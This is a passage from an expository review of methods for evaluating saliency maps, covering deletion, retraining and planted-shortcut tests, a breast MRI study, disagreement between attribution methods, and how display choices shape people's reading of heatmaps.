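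The three basic methods did worse than random removal, except that guided backpropagation slightly beat it on all three datasets with 10% removed. Hooker and colleagues say the basic methods did worse at every level of removal, but their full results include this exception. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than everything else. SmoothGrad-Squared squares 15 noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of such maps.

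The basic methods did poorly partly because their scores were ranked with their signs. This ranking puts strong evidence against a class at the bottom, so the test removes it last. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores first, the basic methods did slightly better than random removal. An entry for this test has to state whether the ranking used signed or absolute scores.

The retrained network isn't the one that the map explained, and it can learn to use pixels that the original didn't use. If two features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed, which is why Hooker and colleagues test several levels of removal. The test also scores a method over a whole dataset and can't assess any single map.

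Blurry maps also have an advantage. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two kinds of removal on CUB-200, another set of bird photographs. Both removed half of each image at random, without using any information about the model. A retrained network reached 71.0% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered, but only 28.2% when they formed a single rectangle.

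Song and colleagues then smoothed saliency maps before running the test. Smoothing can't add information about the model, yet a Gaussian blur improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another smoothing filter did so in 74. The results were similar for ROAD, a variant that removes pixels differently, though some of the differences were small. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also reports that smoothing its own method's maps improved their score to match Grad-CAM's.

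SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may succeed for a similar reason, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects. A smoothed map and a random rectangle would be useful controls in any retraining test, though they would add training runs to a test that already requires many. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs to compare eight methods at five levels, three times each, and used CIFAR-10 because ImageNet would have required too much computation.

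### Replacement values in a breast MRI study

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, September 2026) shows the effects of these choices when the images are medical scans. The study used 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts from a public challenge, labeled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant", and split them by patient into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. The model was a transformer, which divides each slice of the scan into patches and calculates how much each patch should draw on the others. It classified 57% of the test scans correctly and was best at recognizing malignant cases.

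Poolpol and colleagues tested seven saliency methods by removing patches in steps of 5% and recording the model's confidence. Last-layer Attention and Attention Rollout use only the attention weights and give the same map for every class. Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR also use gradients, so their maps depend on the class.

They used four kinds of replacement. "Black" and "white" patches had values ten standard deviations below and above the average, outside the range of any test scan. A third option used the darkest value in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, blocks a patch inside the transformer so that the other patches can't draw on it. These are the average areas under the deletion curve, where lower is better:

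| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| GMAR (L1 version) | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

In Poolpol and colleagues' results, the replacement greatly changes the best method's margin over random removal, from 0.009 with black patches to 0.176 with attention masking. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM take the top two places in every column, and the gap between them is never more than 0.010, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement.

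A score of 0.352 with black patches is therefore close to random, while a higher score of 0.377 with the darkest value is much better than random. Without the random reference, 0.352 would look like the better result.

Poolpol and colleagues used attention masking for their remaining tests because it removes a patch completely without inserting an artificial value. It seems the best of the four methods, although the model may not have been trained on scans with missing patches either. Grad-CAM had the best insertion score (0.637, against 0.621 for Gradient Attention Rollout and 0.505 for random order). Gradient Attention Rollout did slightly better than Grad-CAM on deletion over the first 30% of removal (0.110 against 0.117, where lower is better).

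Methods that use the class may have an advantage over methods that ignore it. To make the comparison fairer, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient-based method's maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, behind Last-layer Attention at 0.407. They suggest that part of Grad-CAM's earlier advantage came from using the class. But the averaged versions also used absolute gradients, so the class may not explain the whole change.

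A detailed record would also expose a small inconsistency in the study. For GMAR with attention masking, one table gives a deletion score of 0.412 and another gives 0.445. The choice between the predicted and the true class matters more here than in most studies, because the two differ for 43% of the test scans. Poolpol and colleagues acknowledge that the results come from one task and one model.

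### Disagreement between metrics

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, asked whether the metrics give consistent results. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and compared four saliency methods and an edge detector. Their metrics were deletion starting with the most important pixels, deletion starting with the least important, and the correlation between each pixel's score and the drop in output when only that pixel changes. They replaced pixels with either the average colour or a random one.

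The best-performing method depended on the replacement colour. When the most important pixels were removed first, gradient times input did best with the average colour as the replacement, and SHAP did best with random colours. When the least important pixels were removed first, which should barely affect the output if the map is good, the edge detector and a method called deep Taylor decomposition did best and gradient times input did worst. Edge detectors give low scores to large areas of plain colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little information.

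The rankings also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the methods rank the same on every image and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values under 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which had made the rankings look more consistent by regularly coming last. The method that ranks best on average over 10,000 images may therefore not be the best choice for a particular image.

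Deletion can start with the pixels SHAP ranks as most important, in which case a high score is good, or with those it ranks as least important, in which case a high score is bad. The two scores had a correlation of 0.77 across images, so SHAP tended to do badly by one metric on the images where it did well by the other. A likely reason is that the network loses confidence in some images regardless of which pixels change.

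Tomsett and colleagues stress that tests on one network and one dataset can only show that metrics may be unreliable, not how often they are. They recommend running the same checks on one's own model. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adapts two of these checks and cautions that a metric can be consistent without measuring the right thing.

### Tests with a planted answer

Checking a saliency map directly requires knowing which features the model uses. Researchers can know this by planting a feature and making sure the model relies on it.

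Sarpong and Commey describe a procedure by Bastings and colleagues for testing saliency methods on text. The researcher adds a known shortcut to the training data, confirms that the trained model uses it, and checks whether the saliency method ranks it near the top. For example, a researcher could insert a made-up word into most of the positive film reviews, train the model, and then add the word to negative reviews to see whether the output changes. Confirming that the model uses the shortcut is essential because a model may ignore the planted word, in which case a saliency map that ranks it low would be correct. A good result applies only to similar shortcuts, so a method that finds a single odd word may still miss a shortcut that depends on word order.

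Yeh and colleagues designed composite images so that they would know which half a model relied on. Half of each image showed a bird or a frog, and the other half showed a caption. They trained one model on data in which the picture always matched the label, and another on data in which they had replaced the picture at random 60% of the time. To confirm what each model had learned, they tested it on each half separately. The first model was 90% accurate with only the picture and 50% with only the caption. The second was 50% accurate with only the picture and 98% with only the caption.

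Sixteen people then looked at maps and judged which half of the image each model used. They were right 47% of the time with the plain gradient, 50% with its SmoothGrad version, 53% with integrated gradients and 88% with the map that minimized infidelity. With two models and 16 people, these figures correspond to 15, 16, 17 and 28 correct answers out of 32, so the first three are no better than guessing. The fourth method had an unusual advantage, since Yeh and colleagues defined its changes as removing the left or right half of the image, and those halves were the two possible answers.

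WOMBAT, the October 2026 benchmark of hand-built molecule networks described earlier, goes further. Matuszek and colleagues know how each network reaches its output as well as which atoms it uses, so they can trace an error in a map to its cause. A small formula of the same kind shows two of the failures they found:

$$f(a, b) = \min\big(1,\; a(2 + b)\big)$$

At *a* = *b* = 1, the output is 1. Setting *b* to 0 doesn't change the output whether *a* is 1 or 0, so a correct map should assign zero to *b*. The plain gradient assigns zero to both features because the output has saturated. Integrated gradients assigns 0.914 to *a* and 0.086 to *b*. On the path from the baseline, increasing *b* raises the output while both features are small, and the method includes this temporary effect in *b*'s score.

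In WOMBAT, the plain gradient and gradient times input failed in the same way when the network's final step kept the output at or below 1. Both methods worked better when the final step instead took the largest value over the atoms. But if a molecule contained the relevant group of atoms twice, the gradient reached only one copy, and the other got no score.

Integrated gradients did well with the bounded output, but its errors followed the pattern of *b* in the formula. For one network, it scored a carbon atom outside the relevant group higher than some atoms in the group, although that carbon had no effect on the output anywhere along the path when the other atoms kept their full values. This network had only two such failures, but another had imperfect maps for about 15% of molecules. Matuszek and colleagues also built a second version of one network that had the same outputs but included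 some redundant calculations involving neighbouring atoms. The integrated gradients scores for this version spread across the molecule.

Two methods designed for networks of this type, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, mostly did no better than random scores. Matuszek and colleagues warn against using WOMBAT to rank methods. A hand-built network is more useful for finding out how a method can fail than for predicting how often it will.

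### A completed card for the deletion metric

Gipiškis and Kurasova filled in their XAI Evaluation Card for the area under the deletion curve. They list the target property as faithfulness, meaning whether the model's confidence depends on the highlighted features. They classify the evidence as computational, without human participants, and link to code by Petsiuk and colleagues.

The card lists as an assumption that the replacement value must be meaningful and must not break the model artificially. Its validation evidence shows that the score is highly sensitive to this value. Under gaming risk, Gipiškis and Kurasova explain that a method could score well by selecting features whose removal creates strange images, since the strangeness itself would lower the model's confidence. They list correlated features as a known failure case because the model may fall back on a correlated feature that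 is still visible, which gives a good map a poor score.

When deletion and insertion scores disagree, the card recommends prioritizing deletion if the goal is to identify features the model needs, as in a safety audit. It advises against using the deletion score without either insertion or a metric that corrects for unrealistic inputs.

But the card has the direction of the score backwards. According to the card, a method that exploits strange images gets a high score, and correlated features can make a good map's score too low. In the definition the card cites, lower scores are better, so the first score would be low and the second too high. The card would be right for versions of the metric that measure the size of the drop, such as Tomsett and colleagues'. The template needs a new field for the score's direction, next to the metric's name, which would have exposed the mistake.

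The card's advice on replacement values is also too general to act on. A better entry would recommend reporting the score for random removal under every replacement tried, and could cite the breast MRI results as the reason.

### Evidence to require, and how to word it

A record for a saliency method should include deletion results with at least two kinds of replacement, each alongside results for random removal and an edge detector. It should also include insertion results, because a map that does well on only one of the two tests may simply be sharp or blurry. Infidelity is worth reporting if people will read the sizes of the saliency scores and not just their order. These tests need only extra runs of the model, so there is little reason to omit them.

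Retraining should be optional because it takes far more compute and is better evidence of where the information in a dataset lies than of what a particular model uses. If someone plans to use a method to look for shortcuts, the record should instead require a planted-answer test with a similar model and a similar kind of shortcut, including the check that the model used the shortcut.

A score and its settings should be in the same sentence, or readers will compare numbers that aren't comparable. For Grad-CAM in the breast MRI study, a suitable entry would be: "On 116 test scans, with attention masking and all patches removed in steps of 5%, the average area under the deletion curve was 0.336 (95% interval 0.314 to 0.358; lower is better), compared with 0.512 for random order. With black patches, the figures were 0.347 and 0.355." The entry should also name the class whose confidence the researchers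 measured and state whether they ranked signed or absolute scores. A hospital with a different model couldn't tell which test to repeat from an entry that said only "Grad-CAM is faithful."

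## Why maps of the same prediction differ

A hospital that repeats a documented test may still get a different map of the same scan. The software may draw different random samples, the patient may move slightly, the manufacturer may retrain the model, or the hospital may use another saliency method. These causes call for different responses, so a record should report the effect of each one separately, measured by changing only that factor.

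### Random sampling

LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE estimate their scores from randomly altered copies of the input. For *f* = 3*a* + *b* at *a* = 1, *b* = 4, the RISE scores in the first section were 5 for *a* and 5.5 for *b*, averaged over all possible masks. Roughly one run in six ranks *a* above *b* with 25 random masks, compared with about 3% of runs with 100 masks. The typical error halves each time the number of samples quadruples, so reliably ranking features with close scores takes far more samples than ranking features with very different scores.

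When there are few features, the software can avoid this randomness. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) used a dataset with seven columns, for which KernelSHAP can try all 128 combinations. For a dataset with 20 columns, they increased the number of samples until the scores hardly changed between sample sizes, and chose 3,000 for both LIME and KernelSHAP. Using the same check, they chose 500 samples for sentences and 100 for photographs divided into regions.

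KernelSHAP's scores also depend on the reference records that fill in absent features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) measured this effect on one neural network, whose 30 input features were measurements of cells from breast tumours. The authors ran KernelSHAP 20 times, with a different random set of 50 reference records each time. Of the 435 pairs of features, 11% changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons between runs. With 200 reference records, the share fell to 4%. They ranked features by their average absolute score over many patients, which evens out some of the noise, so a map for one patient probably varies more.

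Fixing the random seed makes a map repeatable but no more accurate, so a record should also give the spread of each score over perhaps ten runs with different seeds. Most readers will find the number of runs in which the top feature changed easier to use than a standard deviation.

### Small changes to the input

Yeh and colleagues measure input stability with maximum sensitivity:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\phi, f, x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \big\|\phi(f, y) - \phi(f, x)\big\|$$

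Sensitivity is the largest change in the saliency map that can result from replacing the input *x* with another input within distance *r*. Researchers estimate it by sampling random inputs within that distance, so the result is usually below the true maximum. Doubling every saliency score also doubles the sensitivity, even though the heatmap looks the same. An entry therefore needs to state *r*, the number of inputs sampled and how the scores were scaled.

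SmoothGrad often lowers maximum sensitivity. On ImageNet photographs, it reduced maximum sensitivity from 0.93 to 0.48 for integrated gradients and from 1.09 to 0.41 for guided backpropagation. But on CIFAR-10, the gradient's maximum sensitivity stayed at 1.15 with SmoothGrad.

Low sensitivity alone is weak evidence of quality, because a method that gives every input the same map gets the best possible score, zero. Guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad had the lowest sensitivity of any method on ImageNet, although guided backpropagation's maps barely change when the model's weights are randomized. The method that Yeh and colleagues designed to minimize infidelity had the highest sensitivity.

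A faithful map often has to change with the input. For *f* = 3*a* + *b*, raising *a* by 0.1 raises both the output and the gradient-times-input score of *a* by 0.3. The plain gradient stays the same, and both maps are correct.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested a change that should make no difference to a saliency map. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), then adjusted the constants in its first layer to make a second version that takes pixel values from −1 to 0. Both versions have the same weights and give the same output for every digit.

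The plain gradient and guided backpropagation produced identical maps for the two versions, but gradient times input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero did not. The latter two methods multiply by the input value, which differs between the versions. For example, a second version of 3*a* + *b* could receive *a* + 10 in place of *a* and subtract 30 at the end. At *a* = 1, gradient times input gives *a* a score of 3 in the original and 33 in the second version.

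Zero means black in the first set of pixel values and white in the second, so the two integrated gradients maps compare the digit with different images. An obvious fix is to shift the baseline too. When Kindermans and colleagues used the darkest pixel value in each dataset as the baseline, the maps matched. The maps differed again when they added a checkerboard pattern to every image, because a uniform baseline can't include the pattern. Adding the same checkerboard to the baseline would make the maps match, but only someone who knew about the pattern could do that.

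The test is therefore better evidence against an undocumented baseline than against integrated gradients. It is stronger evidence against gradient times input, which has no baseline to adjust. A record should list every preprocessing step and describe the baseline in terms a reader can check, such as "black" instead of "0".

More recently, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that tests that add noise can make the saliency method appear at fault when the network itself is unstable. In one of their examples, random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel caused the network to misclassify about half of the altered copies, and noise of 0.06 raised this to 85%. If the network's behaviour changes that much, a faithful map should change too.

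One proposed measure compares maps only for images that look alike and get a similar raw score for the predicted class. Finding such images requires training a small image generator for each test image. The measure was tested on pairs of well-trained and badly trained networks, such as two CIFAR-10 classifiers with accuracies of 83.9% and 56.9%. An older sensitivity measure ranked integrated gradients as the least robust method on the better classifier and the fourth most robust on the worse one. The proposed measure ranked the methods in the same order for both.

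The objection is sound, but the proposed measure has a weakness because two inputs can produce the same output for different reasons. For *f* = 3*a* + *b*, the inputs (1, 4) and (2, 1) both give 7, while the contributions are (3, 4) and (6, 1). The measure would penalize a method for reporting this difference. Kiourti and colleagues also allowed raw scores to differ by as much as 5 in their examples. It isn't clear that a good measure should rank methods identically on every network.

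A simpler remedy is to report the change in the model's output next to the change in the map. An entry might state that 96 of 100 noisy copies kept the predicted class, and that the maps for those 96 had an average rank correlation of 0.7 with the original map. The other four copies belong in the record too, because a doctor needs to know if the highlighted area can move when a patient breathes, whether the method or the model causes it.

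### Retraining

Two models can make identical predictions while using different features. Suppose column *b* is an exact copy of column *a*. The models 2*a*, 2*b* and *a* + *b* then give the same output for every record, but their gradients are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). Each map is faithful to its own model. The models fit the data equally well, so which one the developer gets may depend on chance in training, such as the random starting weights.

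Caraker and colleagues trained 50 tree-based models on the breast tumour data and ranked the features in each by average absolute SHAP score. The features "worst perimeter" and "worst area" correlate at 0.98, and their order changed 48% of the time, out of a maximum of 50%. Strong correlation alone doesn't cause this. "Mean area" and "mean concave points" correlate at 0.82 but changed order only 2% of the time, because one clearly matters more than the other.

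Those 50 models each had their own random seed and their own split of the data into training and test sets, and 37% of all feature pairs changed order more than a tenth of the time. When Caraker and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed only the seed, the figure was 23%. For 20 neural networks it was 87%, compared with 11% when only the choice of KernelSHAP's reference records varied.

To decide whether the order of two features is stable, they train *M* models and calculate

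$$Z = \frac{|\bar D|}{s / \sqrt{M}}$$

where *D* is the difference between the two features' scores in one model, *D̄* is its average over the models and *s* is its standard deviation. They treat a *Z* of 1.96 or more as a sign that the ranking is stable. That reading is too generous. A large *Z* shows that the average difference isn't zero, and *Z* grows as *M* grows even if individual models keep disagreeing. By their own formula, with *Z* = 1.96 about 19% of individual models still rank the pair the other way when *M* = 5, and about 35% do when *M* = 25. A record should give that percentage directly.

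The recommended solution is to average the scores over at least 25 models. This brought reversals below 1% on simulated data, but averages of 25 models still reversed the features worst perimeter and worst area 30% of the time. The reported figure for averages of 50 is zero, probably because there were only 50 models and so only one such average. Averaged scores also describe what the training procedure tends to produce, whereas a patient's prediction comes from one particular model.

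### The choice of method

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use saliency methods. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. All but one thought the sizes of the scores weren't comparable between methods.

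From these answers, Krishna and colleagues built six measures of agreement. Suppose one method ranks three columns of a loan application as income (+), debt (−), age (+), and another ranks them as income (+), age (−), debt (−):

| Measure | What it calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top features that both methods list | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share in the same position | 1/3 |
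| Sign agreement | Share with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Correlation between the two orders | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs in the same order | 2/3 |

A study could report any agreement value from 1/3 to 1 for these two explanations, so "the methods agreed" means little unless the study names the measure it used.

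They applied the measures to LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They trained logistic regression, a neural network and two kinds of tree-based model on two tables, one of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven columns (COMPAS) and one of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 columns. They used a recurrent network for news sentences and ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, for photographs.

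On the neural network for COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but it compared each method's top five features out of only seven. Any two sets of five from seven share at least three, so the lowest possible value is 0.6, and random rankings would average 0.71. An entry should give the value expected by chance next to the result.

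Some of the disagreement is expected from the formulas, because the methods measure different things. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure slopes, while gradient times input and integrated gradients measure contributions. The methods within each pair agreed strongly, but methods from different pairs disagreed.

Agreement was worse for text. Most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. For photographs, agreement varied with the unit being scored. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole image regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. The methods differed as well as the units, so these comparisons don't prove that larger units cause agreement. Random sampling probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues found that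 using more samples hardly changed the scores.

The researchers then studied how people choose between conflicting explanations. They showed 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies, pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. In 68% of the answers, participants thought the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had picked examples with various levels of agreement, so this figure doesn't estimate how common disagreement is. Participants chose KernelSHAP's explanation in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input's in 7.0% of those that involved it.

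Participants' reasons for their choices had little to do with the prediction in question. A third of the reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and 23% were beliefs that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Another 32% were based on intuition. For example, one participant wrote that it "seems unlikely that all features contributed to a positive classification". Choosing by intuition favors explanations that seem plausible, whether or not they are faithful to the model.

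Of the 14 participants who had encountered such conflicts in their own work, 7 used personal rules of thumb, 5 had no way to resolve them and 2 proposed a metric such as faithfulness. The paper's 86% figure for arbitrary or missing strategies therefore refers to 12 people.

When maps differ because of the method used, a record should list the methods compared, the agreement measure and the number of top features. It should also state in advance which method the researcher will rely on and why, so that the researcher can't run several methods and publish the most convenient map.

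### Different models with the same scores

Sarpong and Commey argue that which of two conflicting methods is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers. But users often have a definite question whose answer doesn't depend on anyone's axioms, such as whether a higher income would raise an applicant's chance of a loan. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether saliency scores can answer such questions.

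Their main theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. The theorem also assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood of the input that the user is asking about, and that the models are flexible enough to bend between that neighbourhood and the baseline, as ReLU networks usually are.

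Suppose a user looks only at the scores to decide whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output near a given input. Among models whose output rises, consider the one the user is least likely to judge correctly, and do the same for models whose output falls. According to the theorem, the user's chances of being right about these two models add up to at most 1, which the user could also achieve by tossing a coin.

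A model with one feature shows why. By completeness, the feature's score is the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, whatever happens in between. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, these three models all have outputs of 0 and 1 at those points:

| Model | Score of the feature | Effect of a small increase at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 1 | Output rises |
| Rises to 1 at the halfway point, then stays flat | 1 | None |
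| Rises to 2 at the halfway point, then falls to 1 | 1 | Output falls |

Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. Conversely, two models can behave identically around the input but get different scores because they differ near the baseline. The plain gradient would distinguish all three models in the table, but it is reliable only for very small changes.

The theorem is about guarantees for a whole class of models, so trained networks might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They varied single features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the scores predicted the effect on the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. No method did well on images,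 but that test changed one pixel at a time, whereas people usually read a map by region.

These results show only that the scores don't reliably answer questions of this kind, not that the scores are wrong. A researcher can instead define the question and test the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters near a given input, they can change it at random *n* times and see whether the output changes. If each try has a 10% chance of exposing an effect, 22 tries will expose it 90% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues give a general formula for the number of tries, which depends on the size of the effect and how fast the output can change. The number grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For 10 pixels of a watermark, they estimate about 20,000 runs of the model.

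A bank that wants to advise a loan applicant about income should run the model with several higher incomes and record the results, instead of basing the advice on a SHAP chart. This test takes little compute for one applicant and one column.

### No single ranking for every retrained model

The theorem of Caraker and colleagues concerns rankings across models. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model's scores do.
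- It is stable if it stays the same for every retrained model.
- It is complete if it decides the order of every pair. (This has nothing to do with scores that add up to a difference in output.)

The theorem says that no ranking can have all three properties when correlated features lead to models that rank them in opposite orders.

Suppose one model scores income above debt and another does the reverse. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say income. A stable ranking must then put income first for both models. But a ranking faithful to the second model must put debt first, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful at once.

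Caraker and colleagues checked the proof and about 300 related results in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. Writing the proofs for Lean also exposed two inconsistencies in their earlier assumptions. The central theorem assumes only that two such models exist. Lean can't confirm this for a particular dataset, so someone has to retrain the model to check.

The theorem's premise is so close to its conclusion that its practical value is mainly in getting people to check whether the premise holds. The paper's summary calls the ranking of correlated features a coin flip, which is a stronger claim than the proof supports. That description fits worst perimeter and worst area well, but not the pair that changed order 2% of the time. The theorem also allows a complete and faithful ranking of the features in one deployed model. It only rules out presenting that ranking as a fact about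 every model the same training could have produced.

The solution is to give up completeness and report ties. Caraker and colleagues offer a short disclosure template in which the user fills in the names of the correlated features, the correlation threshold and the estimated rate of reversals. Readers then learn that the order within the group is unstable, that they should treat its members as interchangeable, and that the order between groups is stable. A longer version adds the group's total score and its percentage of the whole.

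Three changes would improve the template. A percentage of reversals should replace the claim about stability between groups, because that claim relies on *Z* above 1.96. "Interchangeable" is true of the training procedure but can be false of the deployed model. If a clinic enters areas in the wrong unit, a model that relies on area will fail, but one that relies on perimeter won't. A group's total shouldn't add absolute scores, because scores of 2 and −2 for the same patient cancel out but would count as 4.

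An entry for the breast tumour data could read: "Worst perimeter and worst area correlate at 0.98. Among 50 retrained models, each with its own training and test data, the order of these two measurements changed 48% of the time. The order shown here applies only to this model and is not evidence that one measurement predicts cancer better than the other."

### Variation that more computation can't remove

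*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates estimation error, which comes from things like seeds and limited samples, from cases where several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. Better statistical practice addresses only the first. Applied to saliency maps, the distinction gives a different limit for each source of variation:

| What changes | What to measure | What to record | What remains |
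|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | Spread over repeated runs | Seeds, sample count, reference data | Almost nothing, given enough samples |
| The input | Change in the map next to change in the output | Type and size of the changes, scaling, data preparation | Changes that reflect the model's own behaviour |
| The training run | Share of models that reverse each pair of features | Number of models, what differed between them, correlated groups | Reversals between features that the data can't separate |
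| The method | Agreement on top features, order and sign | Methods, agreement measure, value expected by chance | Differences between the questions the methods answer |

Smoothing a map or averaging over models can hide the remaining variation without resolving it. If two features swap ranks in a third of retrained models, a developer studying one model can still use that model's exact ranking, but a summary for anyone else should show the two features as tied.

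## How people read saliency maps

Even a faithful and repeatable saliency map can lead to a wrong conclusion, because software turns the scores into colours and a person has to interpret the colours. Researchers have paid less attention to that interpretation than to the scores. Chaszczewicz points out that the SmoothGrad paper evaluated maps by eye, as earlier work had, because there was no correct map to compare them with. She adds that even with a perfect metric, someone would still have to check whether what people conclude from a map helps with their task.

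### Display choices

A typical heatmap sets the brightness of a region with score *t* by a rule like this one, where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the ends of the colour scale:

$$\text{brightness} = \min\Big(1,\ \max\Big(0,\ \frac{t - p_0}{p_1 - p_0}\Big)\Big)$$

Suppose two regions score 0.3 and 0.6. On a scale from 0 to 1, the second region is twice as bright as the first. If the software clips the scale to between 0.5 and 0.6, the first region is black and the second is fully bright, so a viewer would probably conclude that the model ignored the first.

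Smoothing can make pixels that scored zero look important. If five pixels in a row score 0, 0, 9, 0 and 0, averaging each with its neighbours gives 0, 3, 3, 3 and 0, so the pixels on either side of the middle one now look as important as it does. Taking absolute values makes evidence against a class look like evidence for it. A rainbow colour scale can create apparent edges where the hue changes, while a scale that gets steadily brighter mostly avoids this.

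In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) measured how much the way a saliency map is displayed affects people's judgement. They recruited 90 people, most of whom probably knew little about AI, and showed each person 60 photographs, each with one object outlined. For each photograph, participants saw nine versions of the same Grad-CAM map with different cut-offs and selected those that captured the object. A third of the participants saw the maps as heatmaps, a third as contour lines, and a third as masks that showed only the pixels above the cut-off.

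Participants accepted more versions when the map overlapped more with the object, but the effect varied with the display. Zhao and colleagues estimate that raising the overlap by 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1) led people to accept about 2.4 more of the nine heatmaps and 2.6 more of the contour maps, but only 1.3 more of the masks. Viewers can discount the fainter regions in heatmaps and contour maps, but not in masks.

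People also accepted more of the maps that covered too much than of those that covered too little, on average 3.6 versions out of nine compared with 2.4. The study measured plausibility and used deliberately ambiguous maps from a single method. Still, this tolerance is worrying for anyone who uses maps to look for shortcuts. If a model relies on an animal and the snow around it, a faithful map will highlight both, and many viewers may accept it as a good map of the animal.

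### Minimality, perceptual correspondence and semantic directness

Saliency cards have three attributes that concern the reader. Boggust and colleagues found measures for minimality and perceptual correspondence but none for semantic directness.

One measure of minimality divides the highest score in the map by the average score. In a map of 100 pixels where one pixel scores 10, nine score 1 and the rest score 0, the ratio is about 53. If the software clips every score at 1, the ratio falls to 10, although the method and the model are the same. An entry should therefore state whether the testers used raw or displayed scores.

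The other measure checks whether any highlighted feature can be removed without the model's confidence falling below a chosen threshold. This penalizes some accurate maps. In the earlier example of a street name on two signs, either sign alone is enough for the model, so a map that highlights both fails the test.

People also disagree about whether they want a minimal map. The computational biologist in Boggust and colleagues' interviews needed one because their colleagues can't check hundreds of highlighted positions in a long amino acid sequence. A developer of saliency methods wanted the opposite, fearing that a minimal map would leave out a shortcut. The radiologist was used to noise in medical images and didn't expect a minimal map. A card should report the measurement and let readers decide whether a high value is good.

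The most direct measure of perceptual correspondence compares the brightness of each feature with its importance. Researchers must first establish that importance in another way, perhaps by removing features, which again requires choosing replacement values. The measure also doesn't involve viewers. A simple addition would be to show the intended readers a mix of maps from a trained network and an untrained one, and ask which are which. If they can't tell, the visible pattern isn't evidence of anything the network learned.

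Semantic directness would be easy to test with a comprehension question. For *f* = 3*a* + *b* at *a* = 1, *b* = 4, an evaluator could show people that *b* has a score of 4 and ask how the output changes if *b* rises by 1. Anyone who answers that it rises by 4 has misread the score. The share of correct answers would be more informative than a developer's opinion of how intuitive the method is. The evaluator would have to test the method's intended users, since the consultant in the interviews considered semantic directness essential for business clients and the radiologist considered it unimportant.

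### Which question the map answers

Viewers may also misread a saliency map because they have a different question in mind from the one the method addresses. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, classify these questions along two axes. The first separates "Why a husky?" from "Why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" The second separates questions about narrow classes, such as husky, from questions about broad groups, such as dog. Most saliency methods address only questions like "Why a husky?", which concern a single class and make no comparison.

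To adapt a method to the other questions, Elisha and colleagues mostly change the output that the method explains. Suppose a model's raw score for "sports car" is 2 × wheels + 3 × low body, its scores for "taxi" and "limousine" are both 2 × wheels + 1 × low body, and both features equal 1. With a baseline of zero, the scores are:

| Question | Output explained | Wheels | Low body |
|---|---|---|---|
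| Why a sports car? | Sports car | 2 | 3 |
| Why a sports car and not a taxi? | Sports car minus taxi | 0 | 2 |
| Why a car? | Sum of all three | 6 | 5 |
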